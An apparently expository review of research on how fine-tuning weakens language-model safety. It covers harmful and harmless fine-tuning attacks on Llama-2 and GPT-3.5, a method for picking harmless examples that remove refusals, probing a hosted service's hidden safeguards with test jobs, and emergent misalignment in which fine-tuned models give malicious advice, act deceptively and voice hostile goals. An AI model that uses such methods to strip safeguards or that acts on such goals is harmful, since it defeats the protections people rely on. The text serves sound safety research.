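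A harmless test job might reveal some defences. With the KL penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0 to 1% on algebra problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38%. A very low base learning rate could also cause low scores, but raising the learning-rate multiplier should then fix them. Raising it would help much less against a penalty, because the point where the penalty balances the task loss doesn't depend on the learning rate. The test has to use an unusual task, since the same penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese. It also wouldn't reveal the added harmless data, which left the algebra scores about the same or higher.

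### A design that works with hidden settings

A researcher can't remove the hidden settings but can try to keep them the same in every condition, for example when testing whether fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples makes a hosted model misaligned.

The control should be 1,000 harmless examples with the same kinds of prompts and with answers of similar length. Both jobs should have explicit settings, such as three epochs and a batch size of 8, which gives 375 steps. The researcher should then check the settings the service returns and compare the two jobs' trained-token counts. A difference would mean the answers were not well matched.

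Experimenters should train on each dataset at several learning-rate multipliers, for example 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. With only one, the rate might be so low that neither dataset has any effect, or so high that both damage the model. If the model trained on the control dataset also becomes misaligned at a multiplier of 3, large updates alone can cause some of the harm. If the harmful dataset has an effect at every multiplier and the control dataset has none, the content of the data is the better explanation.

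Running each combination with three different seeds makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 jobs. The run, not the individual reply, should be the unit of analysis. Suppose three harmful runs score 6.5, 7.4 and 8.0 for alignment and the controls average 9.0. The mean gap is 1.7 points, but a single harmful run could have given a gap anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5, depending on the seed.

The provider may change the base rate, schedule or safeguards at any time. If all the control jobs run in one week and all the harmful ones in the next, such a change would look like an effect of the data. Running the jobs in random order avoids this. Repeating one control job at the start, middle and end of the study helps detect a change, although a small one could be lost in the ordinary variation between runs. The paper should list the date, exact model version and returned settings of every job.

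Finally, the researcher should train an open model on the same files, with the same batch size and number of epochs, and with learning rates in the same ratios, such as 1e-5, 3e-5, 1e-4 and 3e-4. These runs show how a model learns from the data when every setting is known, and the researcher can inspect the weights and intermediate checkpoints. The runs don't show the hosted model's base learning rate, because two models that differ in size and earlier training could produce the same loss curve at very different learning rates.

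### Which conclusions the data allow

With this design, a researcher can claim that the harmful dataset made this model version more misaligned than the control did, on this service and on these dates, and can report how the difference changed as the learning rate rose or fell by a known factor. These may be the most important results for someone deciding whether to offer or use the service, because they describe the model customers would get, including any hidden safeguards.

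The data don't show that misalignment begins at a particular learning rate, or that a small change to the weights was enough to cause it. They also can't establish that one hosted model is more robust than another, since the two may have different base learning rates, adapters or safeguards. If a model stays aligned at every multiplier, it may be robust, its weights may have barely changed, or the provider may have intervened to keep it aligned. Good performance on the harmful task makes it less likely that the weights barely changed but, as the added harmless data showed, doesn't rule out intervention by the provider.

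## Does harmless fine-tuning break refusals?

The ten-example attack on Llama-2 trained the model to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also claimed that training on ordinary, harmless instructions weakens refusals, though less severely. If so, a company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service could accidentally undo part of the model's safety training. Most later studies also find this effect, but they differ on whether the data or the optimizer settings cause it.

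### The 2023 result and its settings

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 with answers from employees of the software company Databricks. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for models that process images. GPT-4 graded the models' replies before and after training, using the same 330 harmful instructions as in the ten-example experiment. The table gives the share of replies that received the worst grade.

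| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama-2, AdamW updated all the weights at a nominal learning rate of 2e-5 with a batch size of 128, the officially recommended settings. Dolly has 14,624 examples without the safety-related ones, so one epoch takes 115 steps. An epoch of Alpaca takes about 390.

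If the learning rate stayed at 2e-5 for all 115 steps of the Dolly run, the rates add up to 0.0023, about nine times the total for the five-step attack with harmful data at 5e-5. Even if Dolly's gradients were pure noise, a typical weight would move about √115 × 2e-5, or 0.0002, close to the most the attack could have moved it. The harmless run therefore probably moved the weights at least as far, yet 12.1% of its replies got the worst grade, compared with 50.0% after the attack, so the direction of the movement clearly matters.

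In a further test on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 5e-5 and tried batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful, which they suggested might come from "larger and unstable gradient updates". A simpler explanation is the number of steps. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 16, eight times as many as at 128. Combined with the higher learning rate, this makes the learning rate summed over all steps 20 times as large. Even if the gradients were pure noise, the weights would typically move about seven times as far.

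### From 16% to under 5%

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor optimization choices often cause the damage and that much of it is avoidable. They fine-tuned two safety-trained Llama models on Dolly, varying the number of epochs and three other settings.

| Setting | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
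| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5, 2e-5, 5e-5 | 2e-8, 2e-7, 5e-7, 2e-6 |
| Accumulated pieces | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Attack success is the percentage of 520 harmful prompts for which a model's reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. GPT-4o graded usefulness from 1 to 10, based on the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions. After training on Dolly, Llama-2 failed to refuse 15.96% of the harmful prompts (83) with the default settings and 4.62% (24) with the best settings. The last rows for each dataset in the table come from a separate method, which averages the weights during training.

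| Data | Method | Attack success | Average harm, 1 to 5 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Averaged weights | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Averaged weights | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

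The effect was larger in other models. On Dolly, better settings lowered attack success from 63.46% to 13.27% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 49.04% to 18.27% in Microsoft's Phi-3. But usefulness did not hold up on every test. On complex but harmless prompts, the score of the tuned Llama-2 fell from 80.5 to 74.8, and Qwen's fell from 88.6 to 80.0. (The usefulness of the default Dolly model is itself uncertain, because another table in the paper gives it as 3.88.)

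Kim and colleagues' default run does not show that the 2023 result came from bad settings, because the two studies used different batch sizes. Kim and colleagues describe their defaults as those of the 2023 study, but their default run used 8 examples on each of two GPUs, for a batch size of 16 and about 900 steps per epoch on Dolly. The 2023 study used a batch size of 128 for harmless data, and Llama-2 still lost some of its refusals on Dolly. The two attack rates are not directly comparable, since the prompts and the scoring differ.

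### Did the safer models simply learn less?

Accumulating gradients over 20 pieces cuts the default Dolly run from 900 steps to 45. Kim and colleagues attribute the safer behaviour to smoother updates, but a model that takes a twentieth of the steps has also had much less opportunity to change.

They anticipated part of this objection and trained the slower-learning models for more epochs. The longest Llama-2 runs lasted ten epochs. With gradients accumulated over 20 pieces, that is 450 steps, half as many as in one epoch at the default. The longer runs show that some models refused more often at a similar usefulness score, but not that accumulation helps at an equal number of steps.

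The usefulness score is a more serious problem, because MT-Bench doesn't test what the model learned from Dolly. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* by Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), Llama-2 scored 5.40 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after all of Dolly. A model whose weights had barely changed would therefore score well on both usefulness and refusals. This is a practical concern at the lowest learning rate for Llama-3.2, 2e-8, where 900 steps can change a weight by at most 0.000018, or 0.09% of a typical weight of 0.02.

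A better test would measure loss on held-out Dolly examples, then compare attack success between checkpoints with equal loss. A test of accumulation itself could compare 20 epochs accumulating 20 pieces per step with one epoch without accumulation. Both runs take about 900 steps, although the first uses each example 20 times.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are also hard to explain by step size. Gradient clipping lowered attack success on Dolly from 15.96% to 9.62%, although clipping cannot cap the size of an Adam step. Clipping may have changed the relative weight of different batches, or the difference may be chance. With LoRA, attack success was 3.72%, but LoRA's learning rate isn't comparable with one for full fine-tuning.

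Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights without any training. At a standard deviation of 0.004, Llama-2 lost its refusals while its usefulness declined only slowly. Refusals can therefore be more fragile than general ability even when the change is random. But 0.004 is a fifth of a typical weight. In the default Dolly run, purely noisy gradients would move a weight by only about √900 × 2e-5, or 0.0006. Drift that small probably doesn't explain the lost refusals by itself.

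### The averaged weights

The lowest attack rates, around 3%, came from an exponential moving average of the weights. Kim and colleagues give this formula, which they apply after each step:

```
averaged weights ← η × averaged weights + (1 − η) × current weights
```

At the reported settings, the original model soon makes up almost none of the average, although the paper describes averaging as a way to keep that model's safety knowledge. With η at 0.25, the value listed beside the 2.70% result, the original model's share after ten steps is 0.25^10, or about one millionth. If a weight moves steadily, its average trails the current value by only a third of a step. The averaged model should therefore be almost the same as one produced by ordinary fine-tuning.

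Training may have continued from the averaged weights. That would shrink every step by 25%, equivalent to lowering the learning rate from 2e-5 to 1.5e-5. Such a small change is unlikely to explain why attack success fell from 16% to 3%. Alternatively, the software may have mixed in the original weights at every step. A weight pushed steadily in one direction would then settle at a distance of three times the learning rate from its starting value, or 0.3% of a typical weight. The model would keep its refusals because training had hardly changed it.

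Neither possibility fits all the results. At an η of 0.4, attack success fell to zero, but usefulness fell to 3.29, which is low for a model that had barely changed. Averaging every tenth step instead of every step gave 12.69%. Anyone relying on the 3% figure should check what the code averages and measure how far the final weights are from the original ones.

### Refusal phrases and model judges

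The attack rates also depend on the scoring rule. A reply counts as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!", so a reply that says car theft is illegal and then explains how to do it would count as safe. The rule also counts a harmless reply as a successful attack if it contains none of the phrases. In one published example, the averaged model answered a request for a guide to spreading fake news by saying that you can't do that and should verify facts, but it used none of the listed phrases.

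Qi and colleagues scored the same GPT-3.5 replies with a phrase list and with GPT-4. After one epoch of training on Alpaca, the phrase list flagged 44.6% of replies as harmful, while GPT-4 gave 31.8% the worst grade. After training on ten harmful examples, the phrase list flagged fewer replies (77.0%) than GPT-4 gave the worst grade (88.8%). The error therefore changes with the training data, and a fixed correction won't remove it.

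In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model judge's scores support the ranking of the methods but show a smaller improvement than the phrase list does. On Dolly, better settings cut the average harm score from 0.594 to 0.338 above the minimum of 1, a reduction of 43%, while attack success measured by the phrase list fell by 71%.

### When the settings stay the same and the data change

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on ORCA, a dataset from Microsoft Research with more detailed explanations in its answers. They drew samples of 15,000 and 50,000 examples to match the sizes of Dolly and Alpaca. Attack success was 0% with the smaller sample and 0.19%, or one prompt in 520, with the larger one. Usefulness was 4.83 and 5.04, respectively.

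At the default batch size, the smaller ORCA run takes 938 steps and the Dolly run about 900, so the step count can't explain the difference between 0% and 16%. The learning rate can't either, if both runs used the default. This is some of the paper's best evidence that the data matter, and it weakens the case that the optimizer is the main cause of the damage.

It is unclear why ORCA is safer. Its examples were slightly more similar to a safety dataset than those of Dolly or Alpaca, but the similarity was so low that Kim and colleagues doubted it could be the full explanation. Another possible explanation is that some ORCA answers are refusals, which the paper doesn't report removing. A small number might be enough. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate for GPT-3.5 fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 didn't lower it further.

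Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones from Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to train. Training on its own answers left the model far less harmful than training on the original ones, with the same number of examples and epochs. They concluded that the content or format of the data is the main cause, since the mechanics of training were the same in both cases.

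The number of steps was the same, but the distance moved probably wasn't. When a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, the pushes on each weight average out to zero at the start:

```
sum over all answers of p(answer) × gradient of log p(answer) = 0
```

The individual gradients are then almost pure noise, which Adam damps. One epoch of 14,624 examples at a batch size of 64 takes 229 steps. In that time, at a constant learning rate, noisy gradients would move a weight by about √229 ≈ 15 times the learning rate, while gradients that kept the same direction could move it by 229 times the learning rate. Answers sampled at a low temperature would leave some consistent direction in the gradients. The original answers may do more harm because of what they contain, because they move the model further, or both. Recording each run's distance from the starting weights would help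 to separate these explanations.

Guan and colleagues used a gradient-based score to pick 100 examples from Dolly, trained Llama-2 on them for five epochs, and compared the result with training on 100 random Dolly examples. At the paper's usual batch size of 20, each run takes 25 steps. The average harm score assigned by GPT-4, on the same 1-to-5 scale, was 1.18 before training, 1.21 after training on the random examples and 3.71 after training on the selected ones. With examples from Alpaca, the score was 1.13 for the random set and 3.47 for the selected set.

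The selected examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which scored 3.55. If both selections used the same settings, as the setup implies, their summed learning rates were equal. Some harmless examples are therefore much more damaging than others, and 25 steps on random ones may do no measurable harm.

### More epochs and different random seeds

Published results conflict on whether more epochs make a model more or less safe, so harm doesn't simply increase with the number of steps.

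| Study | Training | Effect of more epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca | Falls from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 on Dolly, low rate | Falls from 15.56% to 8.56% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 on Dolly, 5e-5 | Stays high |
| Fraser and colleagues | Two open models on Dolly and Alpaca | Rises or stays level |

Fraser and colleagues also cite work by Lyu and others in which harm tended to rise as Llama-2 trained for longer on school mathematics. Differences between these studies, such as the model, learning rate and scoring, could explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues suggested that an overfitted model may become worse at everything, including answering harmful requests. In that case, a falling harm rate wouldn't mean that the refusals had come back.

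Chance is another possible explanation. Fraser and colleagues trained every combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. This nine-point gap is as large as the change between one and five epochs in the 2023 study. Fine-tuning made the open models more harmful with every seed, so the basic finding holds, but single runs are unreliable for measuring smaller differences.

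Kim and colleagues give only one figure for each setting. The drop from 16% to under 5% is probably not all chance, since similar drops appear in other models. But Kim and colleagues chose the best setting after trying many, which tends to favour lucky runs. Repeating the default and the best setting with five new seeds each would give a fairer estimate.

In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini was an exception, becoming *less* harmful on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The job log listed a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards.

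### Learning rates and selective restraint

Guan and colleagues varied the settings for their 100 selected examples. Harm rose to a plateau above a learning rate of 5e-5, so they recommend a lower rate as a simple protection. A plateau can also hide differences between datasets. Two datasets can look equally harmful at 1e-4 because both remove most refusals, even if one would do much less damage at 1e-5.

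Harm peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, even though a batch size of 2 takes ten times as many steps as a batch size of 20 at the same learning rate (250 versus 25 over five epochs). One possible reason is that very small batches give noisier gradients, so Adam's steps partly cancel out. Another is that the model had fitted the 100 examples long before step 250.

A low learning rate slows all training, useful or not. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, proposed restraining only the risky batches. Their loss combines the ordinary training loss with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model:

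```
loss = (1 − β) × training loss + β × KL penalty
```

A separate classifier estimates how harmful each batch is and sets β accordingly, between a minimum and a maximum. One version of the classifier uses the model's internal activations before the model answers. Another uses a language model to grade the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs raised attack success to about 97% in five open models. With the adaptive penalty, attack success stayed between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the models' starting rates.

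Under Adam, this penalty can't restrain the first step. The model is still identical to the original, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero, and Adam's normalization cancels the factor 1 − β on the training loss. The penalty starts pulling the model back only once it has moved. A classifier that looks for harmful prompts should also give Dolly's harmless prompts a low score, which leaves β near its minimum. Any protection would then have to come mostly from the minimum penalty, which applies to every batch.

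### Why a large gradient need not mean a large effect

Since some harmless examples do much more damage than others, it would be useful to find them before training. Guan and colleagues start from a *self-influence* score, which is the squared length of an example's gradient. The reasoning comes from plain gradient descent with one example per batch. If g is the gradient for the training example and h is the gradient for some test example, one step changes the test loss by about:

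```
gradient descent:   −lr × sum of (h × g)
Adam, first step:   −lr × sum of (h × sign(g))
```

The sums run over all the weights. When the test example is the training example itself, the first sum is the squared length of g. A high score means that a gradient step on the example would sharply lower the loss on that same example, which Guan and colleagues take as a sign of an outlier.

Making a training example's gradient 100 times as large would multiply the first sum by 100 but, ignoring epsilon, leave the second unchanged. If the test example is a harmful request with a compliant answer, the size of a training gradient therefore doesn't indicate how much Adam's first step weakens a refusal.

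Gradient size does matter when examples in the same batch push a weight in opposite directions. If one example has a gradient of −0.1 on a weight and 19 others have gradients of 0.001 each, the large gradient determines the sign of the batch's average gradient. Guan and colleagues tested a mixture in which 1% of 2,000 Dolly examples came from their selection. Harm rose significantly, especially with small batches. Large gradients may have helped the selected examples outweigh the others in their batches, though smaller batches also meant more steps.

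When all 100 training examples come from the selection, there are no ordinary examples among them, and Adam largely cancels the effect of the gradient size they share. Guan and colleagues suggest that outliers shift the weights further than other examples do. With Adam, large gradients alone wouldn't cause this, but gradients that were more consistent from batch to batch could. The paper's default setup follows the 2023 study, which used AdamW, so the score probably assumes a different optimizer from the one used in training.

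The score also had a visible bias. More than 90% of the examples with the highest self-influence had exceptionally short answers. Averaging the loss over a few tokens leaves less room for their gradients to cancel, so short answers tend to have large gradients. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens did weaken refusals, possibly because safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. But the resulting models gave very short replies and were less useful. Guan and colleagues therefore added a term for length:

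```
score = log(squared gradient length + 1) + log(answer tokens + 1)
```

For a 10-token answer with a squared gradient length of 1,000,000, the new score is 16.2. A 200-token answer with a squared gradient length of 100,000 scores 16.8 and ranks higher. The new score found more damaging examples than gradient length alone, so the method works to some extent even though its derivation doesn't match Adam.

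### Scores based on direction

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score the direction of an example's update. To find a "danger" direction, they fine-tune a model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the new ones. They find a "safety" direction the same way, but train on human preferences for safer answers. Moving the weights along the danger direction made the model less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

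When a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted consistently in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift slowed. Two runs that drift slightly different distances could therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse.

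One method calculates the change that each training example would cause in one step of plain gradient descent. It scales the change in each weight matrix to a length of 1, which removes the effect of gradient size, and then measures how closely the result points towards danger rather than safety. The scaled change still differs from an Adam step, because Adam rescales every weight separately.

Suppose gradient descent would change two weights in the ratio 100 to 1, and the danger direction is (0.6, −0.8). Scaled to a length of 1, the gradient-descent step is about (1.00, 0.01) and its danger score is 0.59, so the example looks dangerous. Adam's first step moves both weights equally, so the scaled step is (0.71, 0.71) and the score is −0.14, which makes the same example look slightly protective.

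How often this happens depends on how uneven the gradients are. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between a gradient and Adam's first step is about 0.80 when the gradients across weights follow a normal distribution, but it can fall to 0.20 if 1% of the weights account for 99% of the squared gradient norm. In a model with millions of weights, a cosine of 0.20 is still far above chance, so a score based on gradient descent can rank examples usefully even if it gets many of them wrong.

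*LESS*, a 2024 method by Xia, Malladi and colleagues, accounts for Adam when choosing instruction data. It trains briefly on part of the data to obtain Adam's running averages. It then uses these averages to calculate the update each training example would cause, and compares the direction of that update with the gradient of examples from the target task.

| Method | What the score measures | Optimizer in the score | Does gradient size count? |
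|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Gradient length and answer length | Gradient descent | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Direction towards danger rather than safety | Gradient descent | No |
| LESS | Similarity to examples of a target task | Adam | Only through Adam's running averages |

The calculation in *LESS* could be used to find harmful examples, though it was not designed for this, if the target examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. One could rank all of Dolly by this Adam-based score and again by its gradient-descent equivalent, then train on the top 100 from each list with the same settings and several seeds. If training on the Adam-based list did more damage at a similar distance from the starting weights, the choice of optimizer in the score would matter in practice.

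## Emergent misalignment and training past the task

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models to write insecure code in response to coding requests that did not ask for security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile goals in reply to unrelated questions. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

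Two controls suggest that the data caused emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. So neither fine-tuning nor insecure code was enough on its own. If the runs used the same settings, the nominal learning rate can't explain the difference, though the weights may have moved further on one dataset than on another.

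Betley and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with a rank of 32 and an alpha of 64, and Schreiber and Goldstein copied these settings for their open models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's service did not disclose the base learning rate or the schedule.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, 7.5% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code control. Measuring only refusals would have missed the change, because the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 99.0% for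 the control.

### Two of twelve open models

For the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein defined emergent misalignment as a statistically significant gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code control in alignment score on a ten-point scale. They used two random seeds per model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap with both seeds. Three other models had a significant gap with one seed, and the remaining seven had none with either.

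That made seven affected runs. In each, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap, and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

```
task learned = drop in code-security score so far / drop over the whole run
```

The table gives the results for both seeds. An asterisk marks a gap that was not significant.

| Model | Parameters | Final gap | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
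|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34* and 2.29 | 36 (second seed) | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99* and 2.06 | 28 (second seed) | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34* and 1.00 | 32 (second seed) | 100% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an artifact of training for too long.

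"Safe" here only means that the test found no significant gap, and the test was much more sensitive for some models than for others. A gap of 1.34 in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not significant, while a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was highly significant. The reported p-values imply that the standard error of the first gap was at least three times that of the second. The evidence for early stopping is most convincing in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

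A model whose training was stopped early can also have a hidden tendency to misbehave. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the two consistently affected models with hostile system prompts. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code control and 74% for the fully trained model. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for the control and 52 to 53% for the fully trained model. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

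### What the later steps do

DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, with 35 of its 43 steps left. (The early-stopping tables count 40 steps.) Schreiber and Goldstein report neither the optimizer nor the schedule, so this calculation assumes AdamW with the default betas. Suppose a weight's gradient is steady for eight steps, then falls to a tenth of its size without changing sign. The calculation's figures are in multiples of the peak learning rate.

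| | Constant rate | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| Summed learning rate, steps 1 to 8 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Summed learning rate, steps 9 to 43 | 35.0 | 14.7 |
| Movement in steps 9 to 43 | 14.2 | 7.2 |

Adam's steps shrink much less than the gradient does. At a constant learning rate, the weight moves nearly twice as far after step 8 as before it, even though its gradient is then only a tenth as large. With linear decay, the two distances are about equal. Under plain gradient descent at a constant rate, the weight would move only 44% as far after step 8 as before it.

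A weight with a weak but steady gradient from the start does not slow down. Its second moment contains no large gradients, so it takes a full step every time and moves another 35 times the learning rate after step 8. Weights that had little influence on the early drop in loss therefore account for a larger share of the movement in later steps. If some of those weights affect behaviour outside coding, misalignment could keep growing after the coding score has levelled off. The DeepSeek-V3.1 results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study did not measure how far the weights moved.

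### Would step 8 be safe in another run?

How much training has happened by step 8 depends on the batch size, learning rate and schedule. By then, the model has seen 1,024 examples at a batch size of 128, but only 128 at a batch size of 16. The next table shows the step at which a weight would have moved the same average distance as by step 8 of the original run, if that run used a constant learning rate.

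| Changed run | Steady gradients | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 16, same rate | step 8 | step 23 |
| Batch size 16, rate lowered by the square-root rule | step 23 | step 64 |
| Batch size 128, twice the rate | step 4 | step 4 |
| Batch size 128, warmup over 100 steps | step 40 | step 40 |

In the last row, the whole 43-step run would end just past the equivalent of step 8, so the model might seem immune to emergent misalignment.

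A run planned for eight steps would not match the step-8 checkpoint either. With linear decay, its learning rates add up to 4.5 times the peak rate instead of 7.3 times, so it might not learn the task.

Even with the batch size and number of steps held fixed, the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 between models, and from 12 to 24 between two seeds of Qwen3-235B. The procedure for finding it does transfer: saving checkpoints, testing each for the task and for misalignment, and comparing it with a control at the same step. Schreiber and Goldstein had no such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead.

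### Model size or update size?

Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, Schreiber and Goldstein found a positive correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment. They suggest a capacity threshold, since consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

But the models did not share a learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each one with "established scaling heuristics", which they neither name nor list. One such heuristic, from Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams*, shows how much the choice can matter. It depends on the hidden size, the width of the model's internal signals:

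```
LoRA learning rate = 5e-5 × 10 × (2,000 / hidden size)^P
```

The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, the formula gives a learning rate of about 2.86e-4, the value in Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study*. A Qwen model of the same width would get 4.7e-4, and a Llama model twice as wide would get 1.7e-4. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the formula covers only these two families, so anyone using it would need another way to choose the learning rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest gap.

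A heuristic like this could distort the correlation in either direction. Lower learning rates for larger Llama models would tend to hide an effect of size. But a step of the same length can change the output of a wider layer more, because more small changes add up. Larger models may also learn the task in fewer steps and so spend more of the run training past it. Size would then matter because it adds surplus steps, rather than because small models lack some capacity.

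The correlation also rests on very few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or differences between model families, could be driving it. Across the nine open models with up to 120 billion parameters, the correlation computed from averaged published gaps is only about 0.3.

Comparing models within one family avoids part of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice led Qwen3-32B to give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. This supports an effect of model size, provided the two models' updates were comparable.

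Other studies confound model size with training more openly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained its emergent-misalignment models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for two epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. It trained the 70-billion-parameter models for seven epochs at a rate between 5e-6 and 5e-5. If the batch size and schedule were the same, the learning rate summed over all steps would be 1.75 to 17.5 times as high for the larger models.

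One could train several sizes of one model family at four or five learning rates each, then compare checkpoints that have learned the same share of the task. This would help separate the effect of model size from that of update size. If the larger models were still more misaligned at every learning rate, model size would be the better explanation.

### Reckless medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether overtraining fully explains emergent misalignment by training the same 12 models on reckless medical advice. If it does, training on any narrow harmful dataset should include a period when the model has learned the task but still behaves well elsewhere. All 12 models became misaligned, including one with 4 billion parameters, compared with only 7 of 23 earlier runs on insecure code.

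Misalignment also appeared much sooner. In 11 of the models, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. By step 4, even a steady gradient can move a weight by only four times the learning rate. At their last safe checkpoints, the models had completed on average 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss, and none had reached 90%. Early stopping therefore did not produce models that had learned the task without becoming misaligned.

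The difference between medicine and code is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress differently in the two experiments. For code they used a test of the skill itself, and scores on such a test can reach their final level early. For medicine they used the training loss, which can keep falling while a model only becomes more confident, so a model at 50% loss progress might already give reckless advice almost every time.

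The benchmark also overlaps with the medical data, since many of its sentences concern harm and human safety. A model that has learned to be reckless about patients may complete these sentences badly without having generalised very far. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only 7 of the 12 medical models got worse. The researchers found a safe checkpoint for six of these, and in four of those six it came after at least 90% of the fall in loss. Dishonesty so behaved more like the misalignment caused by insecure code.

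Even with these reservations, training on medical advice misaligned small models within the first few steps, while training on insecure code didn't misalign the same models. A difference in the number of steps therefore can't explain the different results.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the data matter, using more closely matched datasets. The study crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 harmful datasets of 4,100 training prompts each. Every run used AdamW with a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 16 for one epoch, or about 257 steps. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment spread more easily to other topics than to other kinds of request. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored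 badly in others, but was less affected when asked for a summary.

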